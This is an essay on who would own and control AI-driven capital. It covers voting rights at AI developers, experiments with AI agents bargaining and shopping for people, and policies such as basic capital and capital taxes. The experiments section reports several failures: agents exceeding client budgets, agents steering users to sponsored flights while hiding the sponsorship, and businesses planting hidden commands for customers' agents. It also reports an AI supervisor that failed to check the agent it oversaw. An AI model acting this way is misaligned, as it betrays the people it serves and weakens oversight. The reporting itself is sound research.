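The usual advice to a small saver is to buy an index fund, which holds shares in hundreds or thousands of listed companies in proportion to their market value. It is cheap, and the saver doesn't have to guess which company will win. But it leaves out anything that isn't on the stock market, such as family firms, most farmland, state-owned companies and young private companies.

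In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel calculate that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% by 2025. They attribute the rise mainly to intangible assets such as software and unpublished research. Outsiders can't judge whether a company's unreleased technology works as easily as they can count its lorries, and explaining the technology would help the company's rivals. Small investors therefore offer less for the shares than a large fund that can send experts to inspect the technology, so the company stays private.

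AI developers fit this description very well. A stock market listing lets ordinary savers buy shares, but at a price that already reflects years of growth.

Index funds own small stakes in some private AI companies indirectly. In October 2025 Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth around $135 billion, or between 3% and 4% of Microsoft's value. Microsoft made up roughly 6% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so someone with $10,000 in a fund that tracked the index owned about $20 of OpenAI. If OpenAI became a hundred times as valuable and nothing else changed, that person would gain about $2,000, which is too little to retire on.

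The saver also gives up control, because the company that manages the fund normally votes the shares. The three largest managers (BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street) together hold around a fifth of a typical large American company. A few dozen of their employees decide how to cast most of those votes on behalf of millions of people.

### Chips and data centres

Ownership of the companies that make AI hardware is broader than ownership of the developers, at least formally. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, is publicly listed, with one vote per share. Its founder, Jensen Huang, owns between 3% and 4%, and Vanguard and BlackRock together hold roughly 15% for their clients. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, is also listed, and Taiwan's government owns about 6% of it.

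Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta own much of the world's AI computing power, so anyone with an index fund owns a little of it. But technology companies increasingly share the cost with private investors. In October 2025, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl took 80% of Meta's Hyperion data centre project in Louisiana. Meta kept 20%, leases the site and decides what runs there.

The Hyperion deal is an unusually clear case of investors owning capital without controlling how it is used. The funds' investors have a claim on rent and could in principle look for another tenant when the lease ends, but they have no say over which AI systems Meta trains in the buildings or what those systems do. A grant of data centre shares to every citizen could likewise give people income without any say over the AI.

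Larry Fink, BlackRock's chief executive, said at Davos in January 2026 that AI's early gains were going to the owners of models, data and infrastructure. People who own an index fund own a small share of all three. But the gains from a particular model go first to its developer's shareholders, and their shares carry very unequal rights.

### Shareholders and managers

Economists call the conflict between owners and the people who run their companies a principal–agent problem. The shareholder, or principal, depends on a manager, or agent, who knows more about the business and may want something else, such as a larger company, a higher salary or an easier life. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described the problem in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* in 1932, when the largest American companies already had so many shareholders that no single shareholder could direct the managers.

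Small shareholders have little reason to stop managers from wasting money. Suppose managers are wasting $100 million and an investigation that would stop them costs $50,000. An owner of 0.01% of the company would gain $10,000 from stopping the waste, so she would lose $40,000 by paying for the investigation herself. An owner of 5% would gain $5 million and would pay. If nobody owns enough to gain by paying alone, the waste continues, even though the shareholders together would get back two thousand times what they spent.

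Shareholders have several partial protections against managers who act against their interests. They elect a board that can dismiss the managers, accountants check the books, and managers receive part of their pay in shares. If the share price falls far enough, someone may buy the whole company and replace the managers. These protections keep most managers from stealing, but still leave them a lot of room to make choices that owners would not have made.

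Millidge thinks investor oversight would work much worse if AI systems ran the companies. He argues that investors now mostly protect against the worst abuses, because a manager thinks about one company all day while an investor with an index fund has thousands to think about. AI managers would be even faster and better informed. They could also coordinate with each other more easily than human executives can, and human owners would understand the newest and fastest-growing industries least.

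His argument depends on AI managers having aims of their own. Loyal ones might even be easier to supervise than people. An owner could record everything they did, test copies of them on invented cases before giving them any money to manage, and replace them without severance pay, none of which a human chief executive would agree to.

But a listed company has many owners, so it matters whom a loyal AI system follows. If it follows the chief executive, it strengthens the executive against the shareholders because, unlike a human employee, it will never resign in protest or talk to a journalist. If it follows the board, much depends on who appoints the board. An AI adviser could also reduce the cost of the $50,000 investigation to almost nothing, which would help small owners find out what was going wrong, though they would still need enough votes to stop it.

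### How the AI developers allot votes

At several leading developers, outside shareholders could not outvote the people in charge even if every one of them agreed. Meta has two classes of shares. In 2025 about 2.2 billion ordinary shares carried one vote each, and about 340 million special shares carried ten. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder, held nearly all the special ones. If b is the fraction of all shares that carry ten votes, their share of the votes is

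10b / (1 + 9b)

The special shares made up about 13% of Meta but carried about 61% of the votes. By the same formula, a founder needs only 9.1% of the shares to have half the votes. Zuckerberg could sell almost a third of his holding, which would turn the sold shares into ordinary ones, and still outvote everyone else. Outside investors have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote, but the proposal can't pass unless he votes for it.

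Alphabet, which owns Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, has ten-vote shares, one-vote shares and shares with no vote. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes but own a far smaller part of the company. Elon Musk holds most of the votes in SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026. Similarly, in China, the hedge fund founder Liang Wenfeng controls DeepSeek, and at Alibaba a partnership made up mostly of senior managers has the right to nominate a majority of the board.

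OpenAI and Anthropic separate ownership from control differently, by giving the power to choose directors to bodies that are supposed to serve the public. OpenAI started as a nonprofit and reorganised its business in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and the right to appoint all of the company's directors and replace them at any time. Microsoft received about 27% but no right to appoint directors. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Selling new shares reduces these percentages but doesn't by itself change who appoints the board.

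Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that pay nothing but allow it to choose a majority of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Court documents that the New York Times obtained in early 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights, no board seat and no right to observe board meetings.

| Holder (2025) | Economic stake | Formal power |
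|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg in Meta | about 13% | about 61% of votes |
| All other Meta shareholders | about 87% | about 39% of votes |
| OpenAI Foundation in OpenAI | about 26% | appoints the whole board |
| Microsoft in OpenAI | about 27% | appoints no directors |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust in Anthropic | none | can appoint a majority of the board |
| Google in Anthropic | 14% | no votes |

If stakes worth many billions of dollars bring so little formal power, a citizen with a few thousand dollars of AI shares should not expect any. Microsoft and Google could also influence the two developers by supplying scarce computers that both needed, but a small shareholder has no such leverage.

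The foundation and the trust could protect people who own nothing, which no ordinary shareholder vote would do, but their legal basis is fairly weak. A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Both companies are public benefit corporations, a legal form that requires directors to weigh a stated public purpose against profit. In Delaware, where both are registered, only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue directors for neglecting that balance. They generally need to own at least 2% of the company, or shares worth $2 million if it is listed. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can act against the OpenAI Foundation if it abandons its charitable purpose, so enforcement of its duties to the public depends on elected officials and people who answer to them.

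OpenAI faced a serious test of formal control in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board, which then had full legal authority over the company, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

The employees won because OpenAI was worth very little without them. If AI systems had been doing the research, a threat to resign would have given the employees no leverage over the board, and the outcome would have depended on who could give those systems orders. Company filings show who may appoint directors and how many votes each share carries, but not whether the AI systems would obey the board or the chief executive in such a dispute, which could matter more than the votes after full automation.

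## Experiments: AI agents that bargain and manage money for people

Davidson expects AI systems to invest and negotiate for owners who can't follow the economy themselves. In 2025 and 2026 researchers tested how much people lose when the other side has a better agent, and whether agents stay loyal to the people they act for. Their experiments mostly involved shopping and second-hand goods rather than investments.

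### When one side has the weaker agent

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had AI agents haggle over real electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the estimated wholesale cost. Nine models played both roles against each other and against copies of themselves. They bargained over 50 products at five buyer budgets, with at most 30 rounds of offers.

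To measure the cost of a weak agent, the researchers replaced DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, with a weaker model on one side of the negotiation. Weaker buyers paid 1–2% more than DeepSeek-R1, and weaker sellers received 7–14% less. The comparison covers only 39 cases, and houses dominate it because it averages dollar amounts.

The sellers' loss is measured as a percentage of the price, and it is a larger percentage of their profit. Suppose a dealer buys a car for $20,000 and normally sells it for $25,000. Selling it for 14% less reduces the profit from $5,000 to $1,500.

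Some agents also broke their instructions by going over their client's budget. Qwen2.5-7B did this most often, in nearly 12% of cases, while the DeepSeek models and the newer GPT models did so in under 3%. Several buyers' agents revealed a generous budget when the seller asked and then paid more than the retail price.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded employees' real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees told a Claude model what they wanted to sell and buy, and each received an agent with $100 to spend. The agents traded for a week without consulting anyone. In the market whose results counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

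Anthropic ran three other versions of the market at the same time. In two of the four, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, instead of Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These gaps are about 13% and 12% of the mean price of $20.05. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

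The people with weaker agents hardly noticed. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results. The sample is too small to show that people couldn't tell the difference, and some may not have cared about a couple of dollars. But a real customer would probably find a weaker agent even harder to notice, because these participants saw the results of all four markets and a customer would see only one.

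Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) similarly reports that in supply contract negotiations, whether an agent accepted deals that lost money depended on the model's capability, not on how its instructions were structured. Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) did find that people's prompting had an effect, so careful instructions might offset some of a weak agent's disadvantage, but probably not all of it.

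The cost of having a weaker agent, for someone who lives on capital, would depend on how often she trades and what she trades. Suppose she replaces a tenth of her assets each year. If she loses 2% on every sale and 2% on every purchase, after 30 years she has about 11% less than she would have had with an agent as good as the other side's. If the gaps are as large as in Anthropic's office market, she has about half as much. Listed shares have a public price, so 2% is probably too high for them. Private companies, land and long leases on computing power have no such price, so much more would depend on the negotiators.

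An agent can also reveal how much its client is willing to pay. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) gave a buyer's agent a written description of a consumer. The seller's side could work out almost exactly how much the consumer would pay from the conversation alone. They conclude that better instructions cannot fix this, and that people will have to choose between an agent that knows them well and one that keeps their preferences private.

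### Choosing among many offers

An investor's agent would have to find good assets among thousands of mediocre ones. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers mostly from Microsoft, tested a simpler version of this task. It simulated a market in which agents for up to 100 customers looked for restaurants or contractors among up to 300 businesses, each with its own agent. When the researchers gave the customers' agents the three best matches, agents using the best models came close to getting customers the greatest possible benefit.

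Giving agents 100 search results instead of 3 reduced customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. They also accepted the first offer 60–100% of the time, depending on the model, so a business gained more by answering quickly than by offering a better deal.

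Some businesses in the simulation tried to cheat by using fake awards, fake reviews or hidden commands to the customer's agent. The strongest models resisted most of these tricks, but weaker ones sometimes sent all their payments to the cheating business. A cheap agent could therefore expose its owner to fraud as well as bad bargains.

Later results are mixed. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, find that AI agents search more extensively than human shoppers, and that an item's place in a list affects their choices mainly when they are set to reason less. Reasoning uses computing power, so a richer client could buy a more careful agent. But Roberts (2026), in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, reports that agents failed nearly half the time when the payments company Visa tested them on tasks such as buying a television.

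### Agents that serve a sponsor

The agents in these markets made mistakes, but they had no reason to favour anyone except their clients. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models whose operator earns more when the client chooses badly. They had 23 models run a flight-booking service, with instructions that encouraged but did not require them to favour certain airlines. Each model could recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

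Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. In a second test, users asked for a particular unsponsored flight. When models mentioned a sponsored alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time, although the researchers found no false statements about prices or flight times.

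Telling the models to act only in the customer's interest helped in many cases. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly became more likely to recommend the sponsored flight, whichever side the researchers told them to favour.

These models were following a company's wishes rather than pursuing aims of their own, so the experiment is weak evidence about the misaligned advisers that Kulveit and his co-authors worry about. It is much better evidence of a conflict like the one between shareholders and managers, because the person whose money is at stake does not write the agent's instructions.

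Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether people notice when a system promotes sponsored books. They asked 2,012 frequent readers to choose an e-book to keep from a real catalogue, in which a randomly chosen fifth of the books were sponsored. Afterwards, participants named any books they thought the system had promoted. Each participant's detection score was the proportion of these guesses that were right, or zero if they suspected nothing.

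| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot argued for them, with warnings and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot argued for them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Warnings and labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose, a discouraging sign for disclosure rules meant to keep advisers honest. But the harm to each reader was small. Sponsored books were no worse on average than the others, and people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as willing as everyone else to keep their book instead of taking $1. The experiment measures how far an adviser can steer people, not how much they lose. An adviser that could steer savings this well might cost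 its clients far more, since companies would pay a lot to attract that money.

Users can defend themselves with little effort by first asking for a neutral comparison table. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, tested this by repeating the flight experiment with twelve models. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open-weight models, and from 53% to zero across two older OpenAI models. But users have to know to ask, and two flights are much easier to compare than two AI companies.

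The researchers also doubt that comparisons would protect people from harmful products. When a user in financial distress asked for help, the two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials.

Human lawyers face a similar conflict between a client's interests and other obligations, and courts and professional bodies can punish them for betraying a client. According to *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026), Anthropic has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side, before it lets its own agents negotiate for people. Until legislators or courts set rules for AI agents like those for lawyers, developers will largely decide how hard an agent bargains, even if its owner would prefer otherwise.

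### Whether cheap agents would close the gap

*Agentic Inequality* (2025) warns that people with weaker agents could end up worse off, but also argues that falling prices could reverse this. If good agents became cheap, almost anyone could use one to compare offers, spot deceptive prices and negotiate.

The results from Zhu and colleagues partly support this hope. Clients of GPT-3.5, one of the weakest models, paid 2.1% more as buyers and received 14.1% less as sellers. With Qwen2.5-14B, those losses fell to 1.1% and 6.9%, even though DeepSeek-R1 was the stronger negotiator. Improving the worst agents could therefore help their clients a lot, even if agents remained unequal. Many people now face professional sales staff without help, so even a mediocre agent might be an improvement.

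*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) makes the related point that agents could reduce the power online platforms have over their users. It also describes two proposed remedies for unequal agents: a basic service for everyone, and credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. The basic service looks more practical, because a company that owned scarce computing power would have little reason to use a worse negotiator to match a small customer's, and could sell to somebody else.

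Most of the models in these experiments are at least a year old, so the error rates probably overstate how often the best current agents fail. But bargaining outcomes depend on relative ability, so better models don't remove the gap if the other side has them too.

More capable agents aren't necessarily more loyal to their users either. In the flight experiment, larger Claude and Gemini models treated users much better than smaller ones did, but larger Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models treated them worse. Companies that offer free agents may also need another source of revenue, such as advertising, which OpenAI began testing in ChatGPT in January 2026. People with little money could end up with agents that are weaker and more likely to serve a sponsor.

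### Longer jobs under human supervision

Managing capital takes years of decisions, and in the closest experiments so far, AI agents have run shops. In 2025 Anthropic and the research firm Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the model into selling metal cubes at a loss, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire such an agent. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which newer models, better tools and mandatory price checks largely eliminated weeks with a negative profit margin.

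Agents have since taken on bigger jobs. Ryan's *Will AI Store Managers Be Better Than Human Ones?* describes a San Francisco shop with a three-year lease. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to run the shop and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. It also made at least one apparently costly mistake, which Bloomberg reported in *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

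People often had to save the agents in Anthropic's shops from mistakes. One was ready to sign a contract for onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law banned it. After an employee made unsupported claims about a vote, it also announced that a colleague had become the shop's chief executive. At the Wall Street Journal, reporters talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Anyone trying to trick an agent out of a client's savings would be more serious than these people, who were mostly playing.

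Anthropic also tried having an AI boss supervise the AI shopkeeper. Owners would need this kind of supervision if they could no longer follow the decisions themselves. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the boss approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic suspects the boss was a poor check because it ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots. A supervisor from another developer might catch more mistakes, though it could have a sponsor of its own.

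Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending business for a year, with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. A year is short compared with a lifetime of living on investments. The stakes in the other experiments were tiny, and people could check what they had received. None of these experiments had an agent manage a fortune for decades on behalf of someone who could not understand what the agent was buying.

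## Policy designs: ways to spread ownership and what each secures

Even the most loyal AI adviser can't help someone with nothing to invest, and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth. Governments or rich owners would have to give such people money, services or some of their capital. Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control over capital they give citizens. Philanthropy gives them none. Universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone, gives them a little, because voters can still tax and regulate the firms that fund it. Sovereign wealth funds like Norway's give them more, and universal basic capital (UBC), a grant of income-producing assets to everyone, gives them more still. The proposal that gives citizens the most control would also provide switches that let them stop the machines they own.

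A high place in this ranking doesn't mean a high income. A UBI that cost 30% of GDP would pay people far more than a one-off grant of $1,000 in shares.

### Gifts, cash and free services

Owners of robots might support everyone else without any law requiring it. If each owner wants to do business with the others, and the others shun anyone who doesn't give away part of their income each year, then giving is in each owner's interest. But the owners could drop the custom whenever enough of them agreed to, and the recipients would have no say. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on this.

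A windfall clause, in which an AI company promises in advance to share any profits above some very high level, is somewhat firmer. OpenAI had a similar arrangement from 2019. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above that was to go to its nonprofit. When it reorganised in October 2025, it removed the cap and gave the nonprofit shares instead. The attorneys general of two states reviewed the deal, but the public had no vote on it.

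A UBI gives people an income they can spend as they like. It gives them no leverage, because refusing the money wouldn't disrupt anything, and their only control over it is their vote. A legislature can usually cut the payment by ordinary law, as Alaska's did with its dividend, or let it lag behind economic growth. Suppose a UBI starts at 20% of average income and rises by 2% a year while the economy grows by 15%. After 20 years, recipients can buy about 50% more than at the start, but the payment has fallen below 2% of average income. Growiec and colleagues therefore want to tie a UBI to total capital income, and they expect owners to lobby for a payment that grows more slowly.

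Under universal basic services, the state provides necessities such as food and housing free of charge. These services protect people better than cash does if AI firms bid up the price of land, because people in free housing don't have to pay the higher rents. But they give people less choice, and a government can let their quality decline without announcing a cut.

A state could give people a UBI and let them buy shares, but Trammell and Ho suggest two reasons to hand out capital instead. People who grew up living on wages might save too little, and a state might manage assets more cheaply than millions of small investors could. They also point out that widespread ownership can protect people other than the owner. If a few people controlled most of the autonomous drones, everyone else would be in danger. They compare this to the American Founders' argument that widespread gun ownership protects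 neighbours from an oppressive state.

The argument about protecting others matters most for bargaining power. Individuals have little reason to pay for a benefit that goes mostly to other people, so a UBI alone would probably leave ownership concentrated even if every recipient invested sensibly.

### Shares held by the state or by citizens

A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder. A government can tax and regulate a firm only where the firm does business, but as a shareholder it keeps its dividends and votes wherever the firm moves. A large fund can also buy into private companies that turn small investors away.

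The government in office decides how the fund votes and, within the law, how much it pays out. Citizens control the fund only as well as they control the government. As long as elections work, a fund with large stakes could give citizens more influence over firms than scattered individual shares would, as Trammell and Ho acknowledge. But anyone who seized the state would also gain control of the fund.

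UBC puts the shares in citizens' own names. To revoke it, a government would have to take property from millions of people who could each see what they had lost, and courts and voters would probably resist that more than a cut to a yearly payment. The income also grows with the capital, so nobody has to argue about how fast to raise it. UBC gives citizens less control than it appears to. If 270 million adults together owned 20% of an AI company, they could influence it only by voting together, and a few fund managers would probably vote for them. Trammell and Ho mention shares that would let small owners veto certain changes to company policy. A veto over issuing new shares, for example, would block one lawful way for insiders to take value from other shareholders.

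The usual objection to UBC is that people would sell. In Russia's voucher privatisation, many families sold within months. If 3% of the remaining holders sold their shares each year, nearly half would have none after 20 years. Growiec and colleagues say that UBC would stop reducing income inequality if people could transfer or accumulate their holdings. They mention an older design by the economist John Roemer, in which citizens receive coupons they can exchange for shares in mutual funds. People can't sell these shares for cash, and when a person dies, their holdings return to the state.

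A ban on selling would also have to cover borrowing against future dividends, or people could use loans to get around it. The ban would hurt someone who needs money for an operation, and it would make the asset more like a pension. A reasonable compromise might let people swap one asset for another but not spend the proceeds. They could then get rid of shares in a company they distrusted without becoming poor.

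### Switches that stop machines

None of these schemes gives people a substitute for the power to strike. Trammell and Ho therefore consider giving each citizen particular machines or buildings, with a device that lets the owner direct them, shut them down or even destroy them. They present this as an extreme example of direct control and say that the risks of doing it badly would be immense.

If citizens own 20% of all machines in this way and three in ten citizens switch theirs off, output falls by roughly 6%, compared with 1% in the earlier example of a general strike in a highly automated economy. The strikers lose their income while the machines are off, as strikers do now, which would discourage frivolous strikes.

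This leverage shrinks as growth speeds up. In an economy that grows by 3% a year, other owners would need about two years to replace 6% of output. If output doubled every year, they would need about a month. Citizens would also have to keep reinvesting, or their machines would soon be a negligible share of the total.

Switches would also create dangers. Stopping a power station could kill hospital patients, and a hacker could attack the whole country by triggering every switch at once. Criminals could force people to use their switches, and a rich investor could pay people to use them. Designers could reduce these risks by requiring thousands of people to act together and imposing a delay of several days, but the delay would also give a government time to arrest the organisers or disable the devices.

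The switches' usefulness would also depend on which machines had them. A government might accept them on delivery robots, but it would be unlikely to let citizens turn off its military drones, which could put down a revolt. Whoever wrote the switches' software could also secretly add an override. The switches would therefore be most useful against private owners and least useful against a hostile state or AI systems that could tamper with them. Trammell and Ho note that a state could install the switches more cheaply, or at least more quickly, than small shareholders could get companies to do it. The state would then have to help build a check on its own power while it still had a reason to.

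### How large a fund would have to be

Suppose a country like the United States has 270 million adults and household wealth of $180 trillion, and wants to pay every adult $60,000 a year, about what the median full-time worker earns. These are round numbers. The payments come to $16.2 trillion a year, or 9% of all wealth. If the fund earns a return r and pays all of it out, the share of national wealth it needs is

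9% / r

| Yearly return after inflation | Fund needed | Share of today's wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $324 trillion | 180% |
| 10% | $162 trillion | 90% |
| 20% | $81 trillion | 45% |
| 50% | $32 trillion | 18% |
| 100% | $16 trillion | 9% |

At today's returns, the state couldn't fund the plan even if it owned everything, because most of what the country produces still goes to workers. *Capital in the 22nd Century* considers a return of 100% a year, and at that rate a fund with less than a tenth of today's wealth would be enough.

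But a fund that pays out its whole return stops growing. Suppose a fund starts with 45% of all wealth and earns 20% a year, while total wealth grows by 15% a year. If it pays out the whole return, each adult receives $60,000 a year, but the fund's share of wealth halves every five years, and citizens' influence over firms shrinks with it. To keep its 45% share, the fund has to reinvest 15 percentage points of its 20% return and pay out only 5. Each adult then receives $15,000 in the first year, and the payment grows by 15% a year, passing $60,000 after about ten years. Citizens would need another income in the meantime, so a fund meant to preserve control as well as income has to start well before wages disappear.

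Another reason to start early is that share prices rise once investors expect AI to raise profits, so a government that buys late gets fewer shares for the same money. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) describe public shareholdings as insurance, because the shares pay most if AI replaces workers, just as wages and the taxes on them decline. If AI disappoints, the shares pay little, but people still have wages. They place sovereign wealth funds, windfall clauses and UBC in a preparatory stage, before labour loses its importance.

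### Taxes on capital

Governments that don't already own the capital would have to tax somebody. Taxes on wages would not be enough. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most that a labour tax can raise, as a share of output, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is the capital share and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, the limit is 50% of output when capital receives a third of income, but less than 10% when it receives nine tenths.

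Trammell and Patel recommend a high tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They argue that only redistributing capital itself keeps "real power" widely spread. They add that if power didn't matter, the state might as well own everything and share the proceeds equally.

Such a tax would slow growth more under full automation than it does today. Long-run growth now comes mostly from technology that saves labour, so a lower rate of saving makes a country poorer without permanently slowing its growth. Under full automation, machines build more machines, so growth slows when people spend income instead of reinvesting it. If capital earns 20% and owners reinvest everything, the economy grows 38-fold in 20 years. If a tax takes half the return and the recipients spend it, the economy grows less than sevenfold. The total loss is huge, but people with no capital would still be better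 off sharing half the return in the smaller economy than getting nothing from the larger one.

Owners can also respond by investing elsewhere, and fast depreciation makes this easier. If AI chips lose 30% of their value each year, an owner who stops replacing them has about half as much taxable hardware after two years, without shipping anything abroad. New technology might let firms put machines in international waters or in space, outside every tax authority's reach. Trammell and Patel think a lasting capital tax would need strong international coordination, and they hope AI will help by detecting countries that break an agreement and by making threats to punish them credible.

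Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal by Mark Garman to make large companies transfer some of their market value to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. Each company's contribution could depend on its sales within the country, so moving its data centres abroad wouldn't reduce what it owes. This works only while the country's consumers are profitable to sell to, which they would be if the supershares paid them enough.

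### Taxes on spending, inheritance and land

Korinek and Lockwood prefer to start with a tax on consumption. Suppose someone has $100 and can earn 10% by waiting a year. With a 25% tax added to prices, she can buy goods worth $80 now or $88 next year. Waiting still gets her 10% more, so the tax doesn't discourage saving. A 50% tax on investment income would cut her gain from waiting to 5%. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a tax of about 37.5% on all consumption would raise as much as all current US taxes do.

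A steady consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on existing wealth, because people eventually pay it on whatever they spend, wherever the money came from. A government that openly taxed all wealth would make investors fear a repeat, whereas a consumption tax spreads the charge over many years. If a government could raise the rate without limit and share the revenue equally, even people with very unequal wealth would consume about the same amount. In practice, evasion and household production, such as cooking at home, limit how high the rate can go, and Korinek and Lockwood find that some tax on capital income is worthwhile under those limits.

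They apply the same principle to taxing AI. A charge on the AI services that households use is a consumption tax. They would exempt business use at first, because charging firms too would raise the cost of production. They would mostly wait to tax computing power and robots directly until AI systems absorb much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption.

A consumption tax spreads income much more than it spreads control. An owner who reinvests everything pays almost no tax and keeps all her shareholder votes. Trammell and Patel note that if large investors earn higher returns, a flat consumption tax with equal payments to everyone still eventually leads to complete concentration of capital. The tax would suit people who care only about living standards.

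Both papers also favour taxing things that nobody can make more of. Landlords can't move their land abroad, and taxing its rent doesn't reduce the supply of land. Korinek and Lockwood add radio spectrum, satellite orbits, some mineral deposits and perhaps unique datasets, and would tax monopoly profits for the same reason. But monopoly profits are hard to tell apart from the reward for building something useful.

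Natural resources other than urban land account for only about 5% of income. In a $30 trillion economy, a 100% tax on that share would raise $1.5 trillion, or about $5,600 per adult. The tax could do little about inequality, but if the share stayed at 5% and the economy grew elevenfold, it would pay every adult about $60,000. It would be a better way to guarantee an income than Trammell and Patel suggest by emphasizing its limits.

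They also recommend taxing large inheritances and subsidising small ones, with a grant for every baby. Most people care less about money for their heirs than about money for themselves, and about half of what they leave is money they would have spent had they lived longer. An inheritance tax should therefore reduce saving by less than other taxes on capital. But if a fortune earned 10% a year, even a 90% tax every 30 years would leave the heirs with more than their parent started with. Zvi objects that the very rich may stop dying if AI cures ageing, and that a tax large enough to matter would badly distort people's behaviour.

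Another policy would make rich people spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as US foundations must. If the state confiscated whatever they failed to spend, the rule would act as a 100% tax on saving above a certain level. Zvi expects enormous waste and doubts that anyone could define spending, since an owner could call a research laboratory either consumption or investment. Trammell and Patel also consider a maximum on spending by people with little capital, so that they don't use up what they and their children will need. That would protect their future income but give them less control over their own money.

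### Comparing the policies across scenarios

Growiec and colleagues compared these policies in September 2026 using a simple model. In it, production needs both physical capital, such as computers and robots, and thinking, which people or AI software can do. As long as people must do some essential tasks, human work stays scarce and well paid, and software's share of income eventually falls to zero. After full automation, hardware becomes the bottleneck because software is easy to copy onto any available computer. Hardware owners then end up with nearly all income.

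The long-run effects on inequality have the same direction under partial and full automation:

| Policy | Inequality of ownership | Inequality of income |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | lower | lower |
| Tax on capital or computing, paid out as UBI | unchanged | lower |
| Permits for computers and robots, paid out as UBI | unchanged | lower |
| Tax on energy or land, paid out as UBI | unchanged | somewhat lower |
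| Tax on consumption, paid out as UBI | unchanged | somewhat lower |
| Tax on AI use, paid out as UBI | unchanged | unchanged |

The permits come from a plan by Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, in which countries cap the number of robots and the amount of computing power. Companies bid for the right to build them, and the state shares the revenue among its citizens. Companies would find this charge harder to avoid than an ordinary tax on capital, because they must pay before they build.

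A tax on AI use, often called a token tax, does worst because it falls on software, whose share of income vanishes in the long run in the model. In the short run, it might reduce inequality more than a capital tax would, since ownership of AI software is even more concentrated than ownership of capital. The long-run result depends on software becoming abundant. If one company kept an AI model nobody could match, it could keep charging high prices, and a token tax would still raise money.

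In the extreme, a 100% tax on capital income and a completely equal distribution of capital would each give everyone the same income. But under the tax, a small group would still own everything and would have strong reasons to hide assets, move them abroad and lobby for lower payments. Growiec and colleagues call this point about owners speculative, but it is their best argument for UBC. Their model isn't fitted to data and has no government that could be lobbied, so it can be used to compare what the policies would do if they lasted, but not to predict how long they would last.

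### Accounts for children

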